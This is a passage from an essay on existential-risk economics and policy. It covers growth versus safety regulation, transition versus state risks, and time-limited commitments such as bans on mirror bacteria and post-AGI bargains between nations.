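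In their illustration, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year, and the risk today is 0.1% a year. The yearly risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving long term. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the roughly 35% chance of catastrophe.

The same numbers imply a large sacrifice of consumption. In the long run, people's consumption grows by only 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%. At those rates, the share of possible consumption that people enjoy would fall by about nine tenths in two centuries, while the yearly risk would decline by only 0.4% a year. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the world's true sacrifice is much larger, since regulations also prevent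 some consumption, but no government behaves much like the planner in their model. They acknowledge that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their result.

They also warn readers not to treat the result as an argument against regulation. In this model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads them to impose severe regulations on dangerous technologies sooner.

### When the danger lies in the discovery

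For transition risks, the effect of speed depends on whether risky experiments are more dangerous together or one after another. If the total risk is the same either way, doing them sooner makes no difference, just as pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the odds in Russian roulette. Faster progress raises the total risk if running experiments together adds to the danger, and lowers it if running them together reduces the danger.

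Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that sensible safety policy widens the range of cases in which speed helps, because one measure can sometimes cover many experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new viruses protects people from every laboratory at once, while each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They offer this model only as an illustration and expect other plausible models to give different answers.

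A permanent halt makes catastrophe certain if the present state is risky, but it is the safest course if only new discoveries are dangerous. The urn contains both kinds of risk. An experiment that creates strangelets is a transition risk, because it destroys the world either at once or not at all. Easy nuclear weapons would become a state risk once somebody discovered them, since people could use them in any later year. It would make sense to move slowly before such a discovery and quickly afterwards, to find a defence.

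### Which options to close

People can't keep every option open, because some options destroy the others when anyone uses them. In politics, for example, Popper didn't think a free society had to accept whatever a majority chose, because a majority that votes a tyrant into power gives up its ability to correct the mistake.

A ban on creating mirror bacteria closes one option of little value and protects many others, and a later generation could lift the ban. Under universal surveillance by a permanent world government, by contrast, people would lose much of their freedom and might never recover it.

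When a danger depends on something scarce, a narrow control can replace a very broad one. Inspectors can limit nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, without watching everyone on Earth. Biologists may also be able to limit mirror organisms by monitoring purchases of the special ingredients. The easy nuclear weapons Bostrom imagines are so frightening because they would need nothing scarce. That is a reason to study protective technologies before anyone knows whether such a discovery is possible.

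Some commitments may have to come early because they are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues for allowing some binding agreements while nobody knows who will lead after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, despite the usual advice against locking things in. If two countries each have an even chance of controlling everything, both may prefer a guaranteed half, since half the world's resources would meet most of their needs. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has little reason to share. Waiting for more information would then prevent the agreement and remove the best protection against a single ruler.

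Other commitments should be temporary. Forethought's *Better Futures* proposes keeping options open through measures such as explicitly temporary commitments, preventing autocracy, and slowing a very rapid improvement in AI. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major international laws should need regular reauthorisation and that governments should temporarily ban claims to resources in space.

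An expiry date can also remove a protection that people still need, as happened when New START expired. Whether a measure expires by default should therefore depend on whether ending it too early or keeping it too long would be harder to undo. Emergency powers should end unless representatives vote to renew them, because a government that keeps such powers too long may become impossible to remove. A ban on making mirror bacteria should continue until most countries agree to lift it. Keeping the ban too long would delay some research, but ending it too early could let a single laboratory release an organism that nobody can recall.
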